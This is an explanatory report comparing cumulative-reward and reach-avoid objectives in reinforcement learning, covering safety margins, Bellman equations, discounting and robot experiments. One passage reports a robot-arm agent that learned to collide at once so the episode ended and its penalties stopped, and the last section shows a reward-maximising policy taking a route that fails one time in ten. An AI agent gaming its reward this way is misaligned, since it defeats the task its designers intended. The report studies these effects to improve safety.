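# Cumulative Reward and Reach-Avoid Objectives in Reinforcement Learning

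## What is the difference between a cumulative task and a reach-avoid task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback. A designer must first decide what the program should optimise. This is usually a cumulative objective, which is to collect the largest total reward over time. Robotics and control engineering often use a reach-avoid objective instead, which is to bring the system into a set of desired states without first entering a set of forbidden ones. For example, a delivery robot has a cumulative task if it earns a point per parcel, and a reach-avoid task if it must get to the loading dock without hitting anybody. The same drive across the warehouse can score well on one and badly on the other, because the total depends on everything that happens along the way, while the reach-avoid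 score depends on whether the robot arrives and on its worst moment before then.

### States, rewards and values

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision-maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. The resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose an action in each state. A state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so a car's state includes its speed as well as its position.

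One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it.

The cumulative objective adds such rewards up, usually with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

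r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 22 per cent of its original size. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives early rewards more weight. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a late reward can still dominate if it is large enough.

Either the policy or the environment can be random, so the same starting state can lead to different trajectories and totals. A policy's value function gives the average discounted total that the policy collects from each state onward. The optimal value function gives the best average that any policy could collect from each state. Algorithms usually find these functions through a Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that can follow it.

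In the sum, a flat battery cancels the reward for three cans. That may be just right for an office robot. Sutton and Barto go much further and propose the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. However, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) treats a sum over time as the wrong kind of objective for requirements about what must never happen and what must eventually happen, and replaces it with one built from minima and maxima.

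### Margins and payoffs

A reach-avoid task uses two sets of states. The failure set contains the states the system must never enter, such as collisions, and the target set contains the states it should reach. A function for each set measures how far a state is from that set's edge. The safety margin g(s) is negative exactly in the failure set, and the target margin l(s) is zero or more exactly in the target set. In a simulated moon landing by Hsu and colleagues, for example, the safety margin measures the distance from the lander's centre to the ground or the edge of the screen, whichever is nearer. The target margin measures the distance to a rectangular landing region.

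Throughout this report, larger values are safer. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, but conventions vary across the literature. Hsu and colleagues make l negative in the target and g positive in the failure set, and then minimise, so their formulas appear here with every sign flipped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) also treats larger values as better but swaps the letters, using g for the target and l for the constraint.

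Write gₜ and lₜ for the two margins at step t of a trajectory. The same trajectory then has three different payoffs:

- **Cumulative:** r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- **Safety:** the minimum of g₀, g₁, g₂, …
- **Reach-avoid:** the maximum, over all possible arrival times t, of min{lₜ, g₀, g₁, …, gₜ}

To compute the reach-avoid payoff, we compare the target margin at each candidate arrival time t with the lowest safety margin up to and including t, and keep the smaller of the two. The payoff is the largest of these values over all t. It is zero or more only if, at some step, the system is in the target (lₜ is at least zero) and has not failed so far (every g up to and including that step is at least zero). Later steps cannot make up for an early failure, because the negative g is included in the minimum for every later t.

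Two short trajectories show how much the payoffs can differ. Both approach the target at the same pace and enter it at the last step.

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin, A and B | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Reward, A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety margin, A | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Reward, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety margin, B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without discounting, A collects 1 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 8 and B collects 4. Discounting does not change the order because the trajectories differ in only one reward, which puts A ahead by 4γ² for any γ.

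To find A's reach-avoid payoff, we take the smaller of the target margin and the lowest safety margin so far at each arrival time, then take the maximum of the results. The result is −3 at t = 0, −2 at t = 1, and −1 at t = 2, where the target margin of −1 is lower than the safety margin of −0.5. At t = 3 the system is in the target with a margin of 1, but the lowest safety margin so far is −0.5, so the result is −0.5. This is the largest of the four results, so A's payoff is −0.5. For B the first three results are also −3, −2 and −1, but at t = 3 the target margin is 1 and the lowest safety margin so far is 2, so B's payoff is 1.

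| Payoff | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, no discount | 8 | 4 |
| Sum, γ = 0.9 | 6.68 | 3.44 |
| Safety (lowest g) | −0.5 | 2 |
| Reach-avoid | −0.5 | 1 |

A passed through the failure set at t = 2, the same step that earned it 5 points. Raising that reward to 500 would increase the sum but leave the reach-avoid payoff at −0.5, because the payoff does not depend on rewards. Likewise, the sum does not depend on safety margins. If A's third safety margin had been 0.5, A would have succeeded with a payoff of 0.5, still below B's, and its sum would still have been 8.

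The sign of a reach-avoid payoff deserves more trust than its size. Measure A's safety margin in centimetres instead of metres, leave the target margin alone, and A's payoff drops from −0.5 to −2. It remains a failure, but the number now means something else. Any pair of margins with the right signs separates success from failure in the same way; how the payoff ranks one success against another depends on the designer's choice of scale. (A payoff of exactly zero is a boundary case. Hsu and colleagues count it as success, while Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require a strictly positive score.)

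A safety task, or avoid task, is not simply a reach-avoid task without a target. Hirsch and colleagues list avoid and reach-avoid tasks among five canonical tasks of their field and note that the reach-avoid payoff cannot express the avoid task. A system completes an avoid task by lasting until time runs out, and the reach-avoid payoff has no term for that.

### States that are already lost

Each of these payoffs has its own value function, which gives the score that the best policy obtains from each state. Under the safety objective, a state's value is the lowest safety margin that occurs when the best policy starts there, measured in the same unit as the margin. This value can differ sharply from the current margin.

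A car heading straight for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the safety margin of 30 looks comfortable, but the car will hit the wall at 10 metres per second even under full braking. The car has not failed yet in this state, but no policy can prevent it from failing later.

Removing all such states leaves the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the car, it consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance. Massiani and colleagues explain that a controller needs this set because one that only follows the rule "do not step into the failure set" may reach a state where every available action breaks the rule. A trajectory can stay inside the kernel indefinitely, but in their deterministic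 setting, once it leaves, it fails within finite time. Rao and colleagues note that the set of states from which one particular policy stays safe lies inside the kernel and may be smaller, just as a poor driver can crash from a position in which a good one would have stopped.

The corresponding set for the reach-avoid objective is the reach-avoid set, the states from which some policy can reach the target without first failing. This set can differ from the overlap between the viability kernel and the set of states from which the target is reachable at all. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons for this, and the car example illustrates both.

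Suppose the car is parked in front of a wall and the target lies on the other side, with no way around. The car can stay safe forever by not moving. If we ignore failure, it can also reach the target by driving through the wall. This state is therefore in both the set of states from which the car can stay safe and the set from which it can reach the target, but it is not in the reach-avoid set, because no single trajectory does both.

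Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 metres per second with the wall 30 metres ahead, and the target is everything beyond a line 20 metres ahead. This state is outside the viability kernel because a crash is certain, but it is still in the reach-avoid set because the car crosses the line before it hits the wall.

Hsu and colleagues allow that second case intentionally, because it lets a designer state preconditions. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that must stay out of an intersection until it has reached a position where any conflicting traffic could see it. After that, entering the intersection is no longer a failure, whereas a permanent constraint would never let the vehicle enter.

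A reach-avoid objective, however, sets no condition on what happens after arrival. If trajectory B had a fifth step with a safety margin of −4, its reach-avoid payoff would still be 1, because the maximum can still be taken at t = 3 as the arrival time, but its safety payoff would fall from 2 to −4. The system also need not stay in the target. Chenevert and colleagues observe that vehicles tend to overshoot when they enter the target too fast to stop inside it. They study a stricter task, reach-avoid-stay, in which the system must remain in the target and keep clear of obstacles after it arrives. Their method first finds the part of the target where the system can safely remain forever, then solves a reach-avoid problem with only that part as the target.

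*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, July 2026) compares two ways of controlling a robot arm in an obstacle-free version of its benchmark. One agent outputs joint angles directly, and the other outputs changes to the current angles. Both reached the target in about 96 per cent of episodes, so a score based only on whether the arm ever reached the target would rate them about equally. But the first agent then jittered in and out of the target, leaving it some 20 times per episode, while the second left it in only 5 per cent of episodes.

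### When the outcome is uncertain

So far, the starting state and the actions have determined the whole trajectory. In real systems, wind, other drivers and errors in the model also affect it, and there are two main ways to account for them.

The first approach assumes the worst case, in which a second player, the disturbance, picks its inputs from a bounded range to minimize the payoff while the controller tries to maximize it. In the formulation of Hirsch and colleagues, the disturbance may react to what the controller has done so far but cannot use the controller's future inputs. The margins and payoffs are unchanged, but a positive value now means that the controller can succeed whatever the disturbance does. The viability kernel becomes the set of states from which some policy avoids failure against every admissible disturbance.

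An opponent of this kind makes it still riskier to solve tasks separately and combine the answers. Hirsch and colleagues construct an example in which a point starts at −2 on a line. The controller can push it right at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance can push it either way at up to 1. The controller wins if the point ever enters the interval between −1 and 1, or if it is below 1 after four seconds. The disturbance can keep the point out of the interval by pushing left throughout, or make it end above 1 by pushing right throughout, so the controller cannot guarantee either condition on its own. The controller still wins every time, because a point that ends above 1 must have crossed the interval on the way.

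Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) say in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that planning against the worst case can produce excessively conservative solutions. If the disturbances are random and large ones are rare, a designer may prefer to reason about probabilities instead.

Averaging the margins would be a poor way to do so, because a policy that ends with a margin of 10 nine times out of ten and a margin of −1 the tenth time has an average margin of 8.9 but fails in a tenth of its runs. The second approach therefore scores a policy by its probability of success instead of its margins. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define the reach-avoid event as the set of trajectories that hit the target after finitely many steps and contain no unsafe state up to that moment. A policy's reach-avoid probability is the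 chance of that event from a given state. A designer then chooses a threshold p, say 0.95, and looks for the states from which some policy succeeds with at least that probability. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses a variant with a deadline, in which the value of a state is the highest achievable probability of reaching the target before the forbidden set within the time left.

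The two forms agree when nothing is random. Trajectory A then has a success probability of 0 and trajectory B has a success probability of 1, which matches the signs of −0.5 and 1. The probability form does not measure distance, so a trajectory that clears an obstacle by a millimetre counts as much as one that clears it by a metre. For random policies, the viability kernel can also be defined without choosing a threshold. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) includes a state in the kernel only if some policy avoids failure from it with probability one.

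### Where the objectives come from

Both objectives are older than their use in reinforcement learning. Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible, has long used costs that add up over time. The worst-case version comes from differential games, in which two opposed players steer one system continuously. Rufus Isaacs started that theory in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation while studying military pursuit and evasion, according to *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018). Classical differential games also add up a running cost. According to Hirsch and colleagues, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, the control-theory method behind the margin payoffs, adopted the game but replaced the running total with scores suited to avoiding obstacles and reaching targets. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*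 (2009) is an early treatment of the problem of doing both.

In reinforcement learning, the term "reach-avoid" is used more widely than the reach-avoid payoff. Pan and colleagues find that most work on safe reinforcement learning encodes the goal of reaching a target in the reward, for example as a bonus on arrival. Weihing and Eivazi, for example, call their robot-arm benchmark a reach-avoid task, in which the arm must bring its tip to a randomly placed target without touching a spherical obstacle. But the training objective is a discounted sum of rewards with γ = 0.97. The agent earns reward for being close to the target and receives a penalty when any link of the arm comes within a set distance of the obstacle. The penalty grows steadily as the gap closes, with no jump at contact. Contact also ends the episode, so the agent loses all later reward.

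The benchmark's success test is much closer to a reach-avoid event. An episode counts as a success if the arm touches the target at least once and never collides. This is stricter than the reach-avoid definition because it also rules out collisions after the arm reaches the target. The best agents succeeded in 86.8 per cent of episodes on the UR5e arm and 95.2 per cent on the Franka, and hit the obstacle in 4.8 and 2.5 per cent respectively. Weihing and Eivazi did not train an agent on the margin payoff for comparison, so these figures do not show which objective would have done better. In one side experiment, however, maximizing the summed reward conflicted with the task. When they increased the penalty on joint acceleration in the version without obstacles, the agent learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the negative rewards.

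## How is each objective learned?

The payoffs described so far score a whole trajectory, but a learning program usually works from single steps, in which it takes an action in one state and observes the next. Bellman equations make this possible, and each of the three objectives has one. The cumulative equation has exactly one solution, and a simple procedure finds it from any starting guess. The safety and reach-avoid equations can have infinitely many solutions, most of them wrong, so researchers alter the equations before using them for learning. They usually add a discount factor, which changes the answer as well as the procedure for finding it.

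### Three Bellman equations

Write s′ for the state that follows s under action a, and assume for now that nothing is random. The optimal values then satisfy:

- **Cumulative:** V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]
- **Safety:** V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}
- **Reach-avoid:** V(s) = min{g(s), max{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}}

Hsu and colleagues derive the reach-avoid equation by considering arrival now and arrival later separately. If we count the present step as the arrival, the payoff is min{l(s), g(s)}. If arrival comes later, the payoff is the smaller of g(s) and the best payoff available from the next state. The value is the larger of the two payoffs. Since g(s) caps both, we can apply the cap once, after taking the maximum, which gives the equation above.

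Trajectory A from the earlier example shows the equation at work. We start at the last step, where no later arrival is possible, and go backwards:

- t = 3: min{2, 1} = 1
- t = 2: min{−0.5, max{−1, 1}} = −0.5
- t = 1: min{1, max{−2, −0.5}} = −0.5
- t = 0: min{3, max{−3, −0.5}} = −0.5

The result matches the payoff of −0.5 computed directly. The failure at t = 2 affects the starting state's value undiminished, however many steps separate them. In a discounted sum, a penalty would shrink with each step back, and other rewards could offset it.

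The same feature has a drawback. All four states on trajectory B have a reach-avoid value of 1, so the value does not rise as the system gets closer to the target. If the system could also stand still at t = 1, standing still and moving on would both lead to a state with value 1. A policy that picks the action with the highest next value could therefore wait forever and never collect the payoff of 1.

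### Why the safety equations have too many solutions

A program with a model of how the system moves can solve a Bellman equation by value iteration. It starts with a guess of each state's value, computes the right-hand side of the equation from those guesses, uses the results as the new guesses, and repeats.

This is certain to work if the update is a contraction, meaning that there is a fixed number β below 1 such that any two guesses that differ by at most D at every state differ by at most βD at every state after the update. Repeated updates then bring all guesses together, so the equation has only one solution and every starting guess leads to it.

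The cumulative update is a contraction with β = γ. The update adds the same rewards to both guesses, so the rewards cancel when we subtract one result from the other, and only the difference between next-state values remains, multiplied by γ. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 within 44 updates.

The safety update has no such factor. Taking the minimum with the same g(s) never moves two value estimates further apart, but it can leave the gap between them unchanged. For example, a safe state with g = 1 that leads only to itself has a correct value of 1, because the system never fails and its lowest margin is 1. But its equation is V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 solves. If value iteration starts at −50, it computes min{1, −50} = −50 forever and wrongly marks the safe state as unsafe.

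The reach-avoid equation's spurious solutions are more dangerous. If the same state has a target margin of −1, the system never reaches the target, so the correct value is −1. But the equation becomes V = min{1, max{−1, V}}, and every number from −1 to 1 solves it. A starting guess of 0.5 therefore never changes, and it wrongly implies that a robot standing still outside the target will reach it.

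Choosing the right starting guess avoids both errors. If safety iteration starts from V = g, then after k updates each value is the highest minimum margin achievable over the next k steps. Reach-avoid iteration must start from min{l, g} instead. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses the fact that, with a bounded horizon, exact values propagate backwards from the final time and need no discount. However, a neural network that trains on its own estimates over an unlimited horizon keeps introducing new errors, and without a contraction those errors are not guaranteed to decay.

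### Adding a discount

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, replaced the minimum over time with a discounted version whose numerical approximation is the unique solution of a contraction. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried the idea over to reinforcement learning. Hsu and colleagues then extended it to reach-avoid problems. The two discounted equations are:

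- **Safety:** V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}
- **Reach-avoid:** V(s) = (1 − γ)min{l(s), g(s)} + γ min{g(s), max{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}}

Each update is a weighted average of the score for ending the trajectory immediately and the right-hand side of the original equation. The first term is the same for any two guesses at the value function, so it cancels when we subtract their updates. The remaining difference is at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses, so the update is a contraction.

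For the safe state that leads to itself, the safety equation is now V = (1 − γ) + γ min{1, V}, and its only solution is the correct value, 1. The corresponding reach-avoid equation also has only the correct solution, −1.

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues at each step. The episode then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This interpretation is only approximate for margins. The expected payoff would average the lowest margin over all possible endings, but the equation averages over later endings first and then takes the minimum of that average and g(s). Suppose the margins along a trajectory are 1, then 3, then −1 forever, and γ = 0.5. The average lowest margin under random stopping is 0.5, but the equation gives the first state a value of 1 because the margin of 3 in the second state offsets part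 of the later failure.

Rao and colleagues give a form of the safety equation for systems with both random transitions and an adversarial disturbance. It replaces V(s′) with the average value over possible next states. Here too, the average margin can be high even if the system occasionally fails.

### Learning from single steps

Value iteration needs a model of the system. Q-learning does without one. It estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each observed step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

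Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[target − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the target. Only the target differs between the objectives. The symbol m denotes the largest current estimate in the next state, the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. The last column of the table gives the target for one observed step with r = 1, g = 1, l = −2, m = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

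| Objective | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | r + γm | 1.45 |
| Safety | (1 − γ)g + γ min{g, m} | 0.55 |
| Reach-avoid | (1 − γ)min{l, g} + γ min{g, max{l, m}} | 0.25 |

If the old estimate is 0 and α = 0.1, the new estimates are 0.145, 0.055 and 0.025. An existing Q-learning program therefore needs little change to pursue a safety objective, provided that it can measure the margins at each step. (One formula in Hsu and colleagues' paper takes the best next action with the wrong sign; the table follows their Bellman equation.)

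Hsu and colleagues prove that reach-avoid Q-learning converges to the solution of the discounted equation with probability 1, under the same kind of conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The system must have finitely many states and actions, and the program must keep trying every action in every state. The learning rates must also shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

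A table of Q-values soon becomes too large, so practical systems estimate the values with a neural network, and the convergence proof no longer applies. Hsu and colleagues use a double deep Q-network, in which one network selects the best next action and a second, which changes more slowly, estimates that action's value.

Reinforcement learning can handle systems with more state variables than grid-based solvers can. Ganai and colleagues report that grid-based solvers have been practical for at most six state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion values. Fisac and colleagues checked their Q-learning results against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

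### What the discount does to the answer

The discounted equations have unique solutions, but these differ from the original values. The safety value is too high and the reach-avoid value is too low.

Take a state with a margin of 1 whose only successor is a permanent failure with a margin of −0.1. The true safety value is −0.1, since the system is about to fail. The discounted equation gives

V = (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−0.1)

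which is 0.01 at γ = 0.9 and −0.089 at γ = 0.99. At the lower discount factor, a state one step from certain failure counts as safe.

The error grows with the distance to failure. If the system passes through n states with a margin of 1 before it fails, the first of them has the value 1 − 1.1γⁿ. This value is negative only when failure is at most 9 steps away at γ = 0.99, or at most 953 steps away at γ = 0.9999. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, those limits are about 0.2 seconds and 19 seconds.

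The reach-avoid equation can produce the opposite error. Suppose a state has a target margin of −1 and a safety margin of 1, and its only successor stays inside the target permanently, with a target margin of 0.1. The state's true value is 0.1, but its discounted value at γ = 0.9 is −0.01, so a state one step from success counts as a failure. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 0.089, so the state counts as a success.

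The two errors have opposite signs because the equations mix in different terms. A trajectory's lowest margin can't exceed its current margin, so g(s) is the highest safety score the state could have, and mixing it in can only raise the value. In a reach-avoid problem, we can always count the present moment as the arrival time, so min{l(s), g(s)} is the lowest score the state could have, and mixing it in can only lower the value.

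Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem based on this observation. The discounted reach-avoid set, meaning the states whose discounted value is zero or more, lies inside the true reach-avoid set for every γ below 1. So if the equation is solved exactly, the system can reach the target without failing from any state in the discounted set. Hsu and colleagues point out that the earlier safety-only equation has no such guarantee. The discounted set for a larger γ also contains the sets for all smaller γ. As γ approaches 1, the largest distance from any point in the true set to the discounted set approaches zero, provided that the true set has an interior and the value function is not flat anywhere along its zero level.

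They illustrate the theorem with a particle that moves upwards at constant speed and can only steer left or right around obstacles. Tabular Q-learning on an 81 by 241 grid first produces a small set close to the target, and this set grows towards the analytic solution as γ rises. A neural network gives similar sets, but with some errors near the boundary, where the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

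Discounting also makes it matter more how the designer scales the margins, because the size of a margin can now change the sign of a value. If the failure in the safety example had a margin of −1 instead of −0.1, the value at γ = 0.99 would be negative as early as 68 steps before the failure, instead of 9.

Setting γ very close to 1 from the start weakens the contraction and slows learning. Hsu and colleagues found that with an initial γ of 0.99, convergence became extremely slow and the network did not learn the value function well. They therefore raise γ during training. One of their schedules starts at 0.8 and halves the distance to 1 after every twentieth of the run, up to a limit of 0.999999. Discounting remains a common way to obtain a contraction. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, also uses a discounted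 operator for this purpose.

### Discounting without changing the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, place the discount elsewhere. They multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. For safety, the payoff becomes the minimum of g₀, γg₁, γ²g₂ and so on. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign, so the payoff is negative exactly when some margin on the trajectory is negative. In discrete steps, the Bellman equation is

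V(s) = min{g(s), γ max over a of V(s′)}

The update is a contraction because γ now multiplies the next value directly. With γ = 0.9, the value in the example with a failure one step ahead is min{1, 0.9 × (−0.1)} = −0.09. The value stays negative for any γ above zero and any number of steps before failure.

El-Hajj and colleagues work in continuous time and start from a discounted value function that earlier control research described with a differential equation. They prove that this function is the only fixed point of their Bellman operator. In the numerical version, each update simulates the system over a short interval in finer time steps, records the lowest discounted margin, and compares it with the discounted value at the end of the interval.

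The operator was tested on two small systems. In the first, a point on a line had to reach a target by accelerating or braking. The network's values closely matched a numerical reference, but every state can reach the target eventually, so there was no boundary to compare. In the second, harder test, a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer had to avoid a disc. The boundary of the learned safe set aligned well with that from an undiscounted solver, although the values differed in size.

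This exactness has drawbacks over an infinite horizon. A system that never fails has positive margins forever, but the discount shrinks them towards zero, so every permanently safe state has a value of exactly 0. The value therefore doesn't show how much room the system has to spare, and a small network error can make it positive or negative. Distant failures are also hard to detect. At the experiments' discount rate of 1 per second, a failure ten seconds away counts for less than 0.005 per cent of its margin. The exact solution still has the correct sign, but a network has to estimate a tiny number accurately to reproduce it.

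El-Hajj and colleagues leave the infinite-horizon reach-avoid case to future work and do not prove that training with a neural network converges to the operator's solution. Their experiments also use a known model of the dynamics instead of learning from interaction. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* applies the same kind of discount to both margins of a reach-avoid problem over a bounded horizon. This discount is optional and encourages earlier arrival, to address the problem of a policy that waits forever. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead obtains an exact reachable set by using a discounted running cost in place of a minimum over time.

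### A contraction from time slices

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, do without a discount altogether. They divide a finite horizon into time slices and solve them from the last to the first. If t is the current slice and t⁺ the next one, whose values the program has already computed, the safety equation becomes

V(s, t) = min{g(s), (1 − β)V(s, t⁺) + β max over a of V(s′, t)}

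Here s′ is the state a short move away from s. The weight β is the time between slices divided by the sum of that time and the duration of the move, so it is always below 1. The known values at t⁺ anchor the solution, as g(s) does in the discounted equation, but they do not bias it in the same way. Lee and colleagues prove that the solution converges to the true undiscounted value as both time intervals shrink to zero.

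Lee and colleagues compared *Contract2Reach* with networks that learn by reducing the error in the underlying differential equation. For a simulated vertical drone, 0.06 per cent of the states that *Contract2Reach* labelled safe led to failure under its own controller, against 1.41 per cent for the best competing method. On a 40-dimensional test system, *Contract2Reach* had the higher error rate, at 3.04 per cent against 0.25 per cent. However, the competitor's safe-set boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 per cent of the two-dimensional slices examined, compared with 27 per cent for *Contract2Reach*. An error rate averaged over all states can miss such mistakes because random samples rarely land near the boundary in 40 dimensions.

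### Looking further ahead

With the one-step equations, information about a failure travels back only one step per update. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem and the conflicting demands on γ, which must be below 1 for stable learning but close to 1 for an accurate answer. The method evaluates a fixed policy, so it learns whether a robot will stay safe under its current controller but does not search for a better one.

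For each state in a recorded trajectory, the program builds a training target as follows:

1. It draws a random look-ahead of n steps. The probability of n = k is (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, so the average look-ahead is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99.
2. It finds the lowest safety margin recorded over those n steps, including the current one.
3. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the network's current estimate for the state n steps ahead, and takes the smaller of the two numbers. Otherwise it uses the recorded margins alone.

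The recorded margins do not depend on the network's estimate, so two estimates can produce different targets only when step 3 includes the estimate. This makes the update a contraction for every δ below 1, with a factor equal to the average of δⁿ. For λ = δ = 0.99 the factor is about 0.5, so an exact update guarantees a reduction in error of about half, whereas the discounted equation with γ = 0.99 guarantees only 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution approaches the true lowest margin as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed.

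For λ below 1, the solution can still be too high because a short look-ahead may stop before the failure, but the error is much smaller than with the discounted equation. In the earlier chain of states with a margin of 1 that ends in a failure of −0.1, the exact solution for λ = δ = 0.99 is negative up to 49 steps before failure, compared with 9 steps for the discounted equation with γ = 0.99.

Setting λ = 0 fixes the look-ahead at one step. The average target is then (1 − δ)g(s) + δ min{g(s), V(s′)}. This is the discounted safety equation for a fixed policy, with δ in place of γ, so the older method is a special case of the newer one.

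Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In simulation, the robot had 37 joints and walked on flat ground, on rough terrain, or on flat ground while balls flew at it. It counted as unsafe if it sank too low, tilted more than 45 degrees or, in the ball task, was hit. The researchers trained a walking policy, then disturbed the robot and recorded what happened. For the hardware tests, they trained the safety value in simulation and applied it to a real robot with 29 joints while they pushed it or threw balls at it.

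The table compares λ-reachability (λ = 0.99) with the discounted equation, whose γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. "Warning time" is the average share of the time before a failure during which the learned value indicated danger. "Missed" is the share of states leading to failure that the learned value labelled safe.

| Task | Warning time, λ | Warning time, discounted | Missed, λ | Missed, discounted |
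|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Rough terrain, simulated | 97.92% | 21.94% | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 99.40% | 22.61% | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 80.91% | 62.07% | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 73.59% | 13.52% | 30.54% | 72.20% |

The error in the predicted margin also matters, because an alarm that never switched off would score perfectly on both measures. The mean squared error fell from 1.04 to 0.09 on simulated flat ground, but only from 0.18 to 0.13 in the simulated ball task.

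The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from faster learning and how much from a less biased solution. The discounted baseline went no higher than γ = 0.99, well below the values that Hsu and colleagues reached, and the simulated comparison lasted only 2,000 training steps. The run with λ = 0 did about as badly as the baseline, with a warning time of 26.39 per cent on flat ground, but it solves essentially the same equation, so it cannot separate the two explanations. In the hardware comparison, λ-reachability also had training terms that the baseline lacked, including one that rewarded the correct sign.

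Starting values still matter in practice. Chen and colleagues found that if the network starts with pessimistic values, false predictions of failure spread to earlier states and reinforce themselves, like the guess of −50 for the safe state that leads to itself. They therefore initialise the network to rate every state as very safe, and use recorded failures to correct the ratings that are too high.

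A longer look-ahead was not always better on the real robot. On flat ground, λ = 0.5, which looks ahead two steps on average, gave a warning time of 84.26 per cent and missed 18.77 per cent of the states leading to failure. Both results were slightly better than with λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make distant events harder to predict, whereas looking further ahead helps with a ball tracked by motion capture because its path is smooth. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the time failures usually take to develop.

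## Why can the policy with the highest reward be unsafe?

Bad training can make any policy unsafe. But even a policy derived from an exact solution of the cumulative Bellman equation can be unsafe, because it may take a risk that a reach-avoid policy would avoid.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route takes 1 step and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot fails and the episode ends. The long route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The robot earns a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing else. With γ = 0.95, the expected discounted rewards are:

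- **Short route:** 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855
- **Long route:** 0.95²⁰ = 0.358

The policy with the highest reward takes the short route and fails one time in ten. A policy that maximises the probability of reach-avoid success takes the long route, which succeeds with probability 1 rather than 0.9. More training would not change the first policy's choice, because the short route has the higher score, 0.855.

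The discount accounts for the whole difference here, as other values of γ show:

| γ | Short route | Long route | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.358 | Short |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.818 | Short |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.980 | Long |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Long |

The long route has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.9945, so the common setting of 0.99 is too low. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of arriving. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for systems that can never leave the target or the failure set once they enter it. If such a system receives a reward of 1 for every step in the target, its undiscounted long-run average reward equals its probability of reaching the target before failing.

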